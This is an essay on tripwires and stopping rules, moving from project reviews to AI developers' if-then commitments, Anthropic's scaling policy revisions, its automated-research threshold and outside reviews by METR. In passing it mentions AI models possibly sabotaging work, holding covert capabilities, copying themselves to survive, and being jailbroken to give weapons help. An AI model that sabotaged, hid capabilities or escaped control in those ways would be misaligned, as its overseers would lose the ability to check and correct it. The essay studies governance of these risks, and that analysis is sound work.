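People learn to ignore a tripwire that goes off too often. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 projects are failing, and that a signal catches 8 of them but also goes off for 18 of the 90 sound ones. The company then holds 26 reviews and finds nothing wrong in 18 of them. After a year or two, managers will probably treat a review as a formality.

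A second measure can help here too, but the company has to use it differently. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently. If the company holds a review only when both measures give a warning, it will hold about ten reviews, only three or four of them false alarms, but it will miss between three and four failing projects instead of two. If it holds a review when either measure gives a warning, it will miss almost none, but it will hold about 42 reviews, 32 of them false alarms. Catching gaming requires a review when either measure gives a warning, so a company can't use the same pair of measures to solve both problems.

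The last failure is to drop a good project. People may do this simply because the budget has run out, as Heath found in 1995, or because the original plan was unrealistic. *Get fat fast*, a study of stage-gate reviews, looks at projects whose workload companies usually underestimate at the start. Such a project could miss an early deadline even if the product was good. Companies often discover these mistakes only when a competitor succeeds with something similar.

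The natural remedy is to plan a review instead of a stop, and Henderson and colleagues tested something similar. When scores had been improving, most people who had planned to think about their strategy kept it, while most who had planned to switch gave it up.

Dropping a good project can also affect the next decision. In two experiments with 302 innovation managers in total, Nickel and colleagues compared the effects of keeping a bad project and abandoning a good one. Managers who had abandoned a good project expected to feel more regret about dropping another. This made those who focus strongly on possible gains more likely to continue with a new project that was failing. The experiments didn't involve tripwires, but they suggest that a manager who stopped a project because of a tripwire and regretted it may be less willing to do so again.

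## If-then commitments in AI governance

AI developers have made promises that resemble tripwires, for risks much larger than a failed product. An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model reaches a stated capability, stated protections will be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains the idea through a single worked example. He had helped to develop such commitments the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted them. (Elsewhere in AI safety, "tripwire" can also mean a mechanism that detects dangerous behavior by an AI system.)

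### A model that could replace a weapons expert

Few people know how to produce a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those would want to. But an expert might be able to guide a novice by exchanging messages, photographs and video. If an AI model could give the same guidance, anyone with access to it could get expert help.

Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" part of the promise a tripwire capability. In this case, it is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A substantial chance, he suggests, might mean more than 10 percent.

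A developer whose model can do this must reliably keep even determined users from getting the advice. It must also make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

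The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky describes substitutes. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of the model over Slack, note where the novices need the most help, and use those points to write questions for real models. The cheapest method is to ask the model about chemistry and biology.

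Simple tests are informative mainly when the model does badly. A model that can't answer questions about making a dangerous weapon probably can't guide someone through the whole process, but one that answers them well may still be far from able to. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests developers could run within about a year. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could show that it lacked the capability, and the developer should arguably act as if the model had it.

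### Agreeing before the danger appears

A developer that makes an if-then commitment decides in advance what it will do, whereas a company that misses the Heaths' 20 percent market-share target only has to hold a discussion. The commitment is closer to a stopping rule, except that the developer can resume once the protections are ready. Most of the judgment lies in deciding whether the model has the capability, which is much harder to observe than market share.

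Deciding the response early can help people who disagree about the danger. Let *p* be the chance that the capability appears, *B* the damage that the protections would then prevent, *C* the cost of the protections and *T* the cost of testing. The commitment is worth making when

*p*(*B* − *C*) > *T*.

Suppose the protections would cost $1 billion and prevent $5 billion in damage, and testing costs $10 million. The expected benefit of testing is $2 billion for someone who puts *p* at 50 percent and $40 million for someone who puts it at 1 percent, which is still four times the cost of testing. A sceptic should refuse to test only if *p* is below 0.25 percent.

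In practice, people also disagree about *B* and *C*, and Karnofsky acknowledges that some people doubt anyone can usefully weigh them in advance. He tries to limit the disagreement by choosing threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. His six candidates include large gains in a state's ability to conduct cyber operations, much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research itself.

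A commitment also gives a developer a reason to prepare. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company that expects a dangerous capability in two years knows roughly when the security has to be ready. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its requirements in time.

By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies had said they would publish something similar. These early frameworks differed in how much the companies decided in advance. OpenAI ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after protections, or developing it further if the risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible protections,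 but would decide case by case which protections a capability required.

### When tests can't rule a capability out

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the protections it would need once a model could give serious help with weapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had this capability, but could no longer clearly rule it out. This is one answer to the objection that no test can prove a capability absent, since the developer can treat its own uncertainty as the signal to act.

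About a week earlier, Anthropic had relaxed the security standard that it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it had to withstand, and Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that weapons misuse would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's restrictions) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before it had to meet the standard.

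Anthropic found it harder to act on its uncertainty about models' ability to automate AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this capability, but conceded that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which covered some of what crossing the threshold would have required. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

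### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to having adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to delay training or release. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with two lists, one of the company's own plans and one of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

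Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their protections. Anthropic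 admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It may pause at other times but doesn't have to.

The new policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, many with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them, building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early. The dates may well speed up the work, but they aren't tripwires, because missing one doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider training or releasing a model.

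A comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses numbers to illustrate the argument against pausing alone. Suppose a developer thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then seems worse than continuing, even though continuing carries an appalling 20 percent chance of disaster. But several developers can believe this at once. If each considers itself the careful one, they will all keep going, even if they would all prefer a general slowdown. The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem.

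Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that regulation and probably international coordination would be necessary. In the meantime, he suggested, a developer could include an escape clause releasing it from its promise if a rival that did not follow the same rules was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause keeps the promise in force until a rival gives the developer a reason to drop it. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy mostly reverses this, since Anthropic has to pause only if it has good evidence about its rivals.

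People disagreed about how much had changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast." GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

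GovAI is right that an empty promise is worse than none, because it can persuade regulators and the public that they don't need to act. But a promise that would be damaging to break still restrains a company somewhat, even if the company might eventually break it. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to explain publicly why it wasn't pausing, while the new one usually requires it to explain only why it thinks the risk is acceptable.

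### Twice as fast

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define a signal in advance. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

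Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies to a ninefold gain. At double speed, a single year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The July revision dealt with a case the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools double it, so it continues at the old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress would not speed up if the two effects continued to cancel out. The revision fits the threshold's stated purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway improvement. It also made the threshold harder to meet under one interpretation, only months before the company met it.

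In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of its report, the company was less certain and called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor overall, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The estimate is so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost meaningless. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

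In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

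Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause, because under version 3.4 a compulsory delay also depends on what competitors are doing. Anthropic would have trouble showing a clear lead when American companies are, as its chief executive wrote that month, "rarely more than a few months apart." The threshold had become closer to the Heaths' kind of tripwire, a reason to examine the situation and report on it, than to the commitment in Karnofsky's example.

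### Pauses without tripwires

Anthropic did delay a model that November, but for another reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In the passage, which StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explained that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

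Anthropic paused without a tripwire, since no date, limit or sign chosen in advance made it reconsider its course. The same is true of a pause at OpenAI earlier in the year. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The breach was a signal, but nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI had decided beforehand that such a breach would be a reason to stop.

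Leaders can evidently slow down without an if-then commitment, but a pause they design themselves is hard for others to check. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that lying about a pause in public would be risky, because an employee could expose it. They could have settled the matter by comparing the pause with a published standard if Anthropic had announced in the spring what security it would require before training in November.

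Amodei also announced an experimental wait. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. This comes closer to a tripwire because the signal, the completion of such a model, is fixed in advance. As Lotz describes it, though, nobody has to decide anything when the 14 days are over. If the research starts automatically on day 15, the wait is a small speed limit, which is how Amodei presented it. It would become a tripwire if someone had to review the model's test results before the research could begin.

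### Who judges whether the promise was kept

Companies write these commitments, test their own models and decide what the results mean. Executives in the product experiments did better when someone else set the rule or made the decision, and an AI developer has far more money at stake than they did. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway.

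METR provides an outside opinion, though it has no power to stop a model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with models acting against human intentions. Anthropic's first claim there is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. This matters for the commitments because reassurance based on limited capability stops holding as models improve.

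The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The later investigation of research speed had much deeper access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and it would be odd for a safety policy to speed up competitors. Still, the public has METR's conclusions about the threshold without most of the evidence for them.

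Outsiders can also look for lowered standards using what some people call retroactive if-then commitments. They ask what a careful developer would have promised a few years ago if it had foreseen today's models, and argue that developers should act on that promise now. This helps people avoid growing used to each new capability as it arrives. But the method relies on hindsight. Anyone can invent a strict promise that nobody made, and what people have learned since then might justify a looser one.

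Comparing a revised commitment with the original is more reliable when the original is in writing. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger protections, known as ASL-3. In October 2024 it made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer thought that the level of ability it had first considered required ASL-3 protections. Readers can dispute this explanation only because Anthropic published both versions and its reason for the change.
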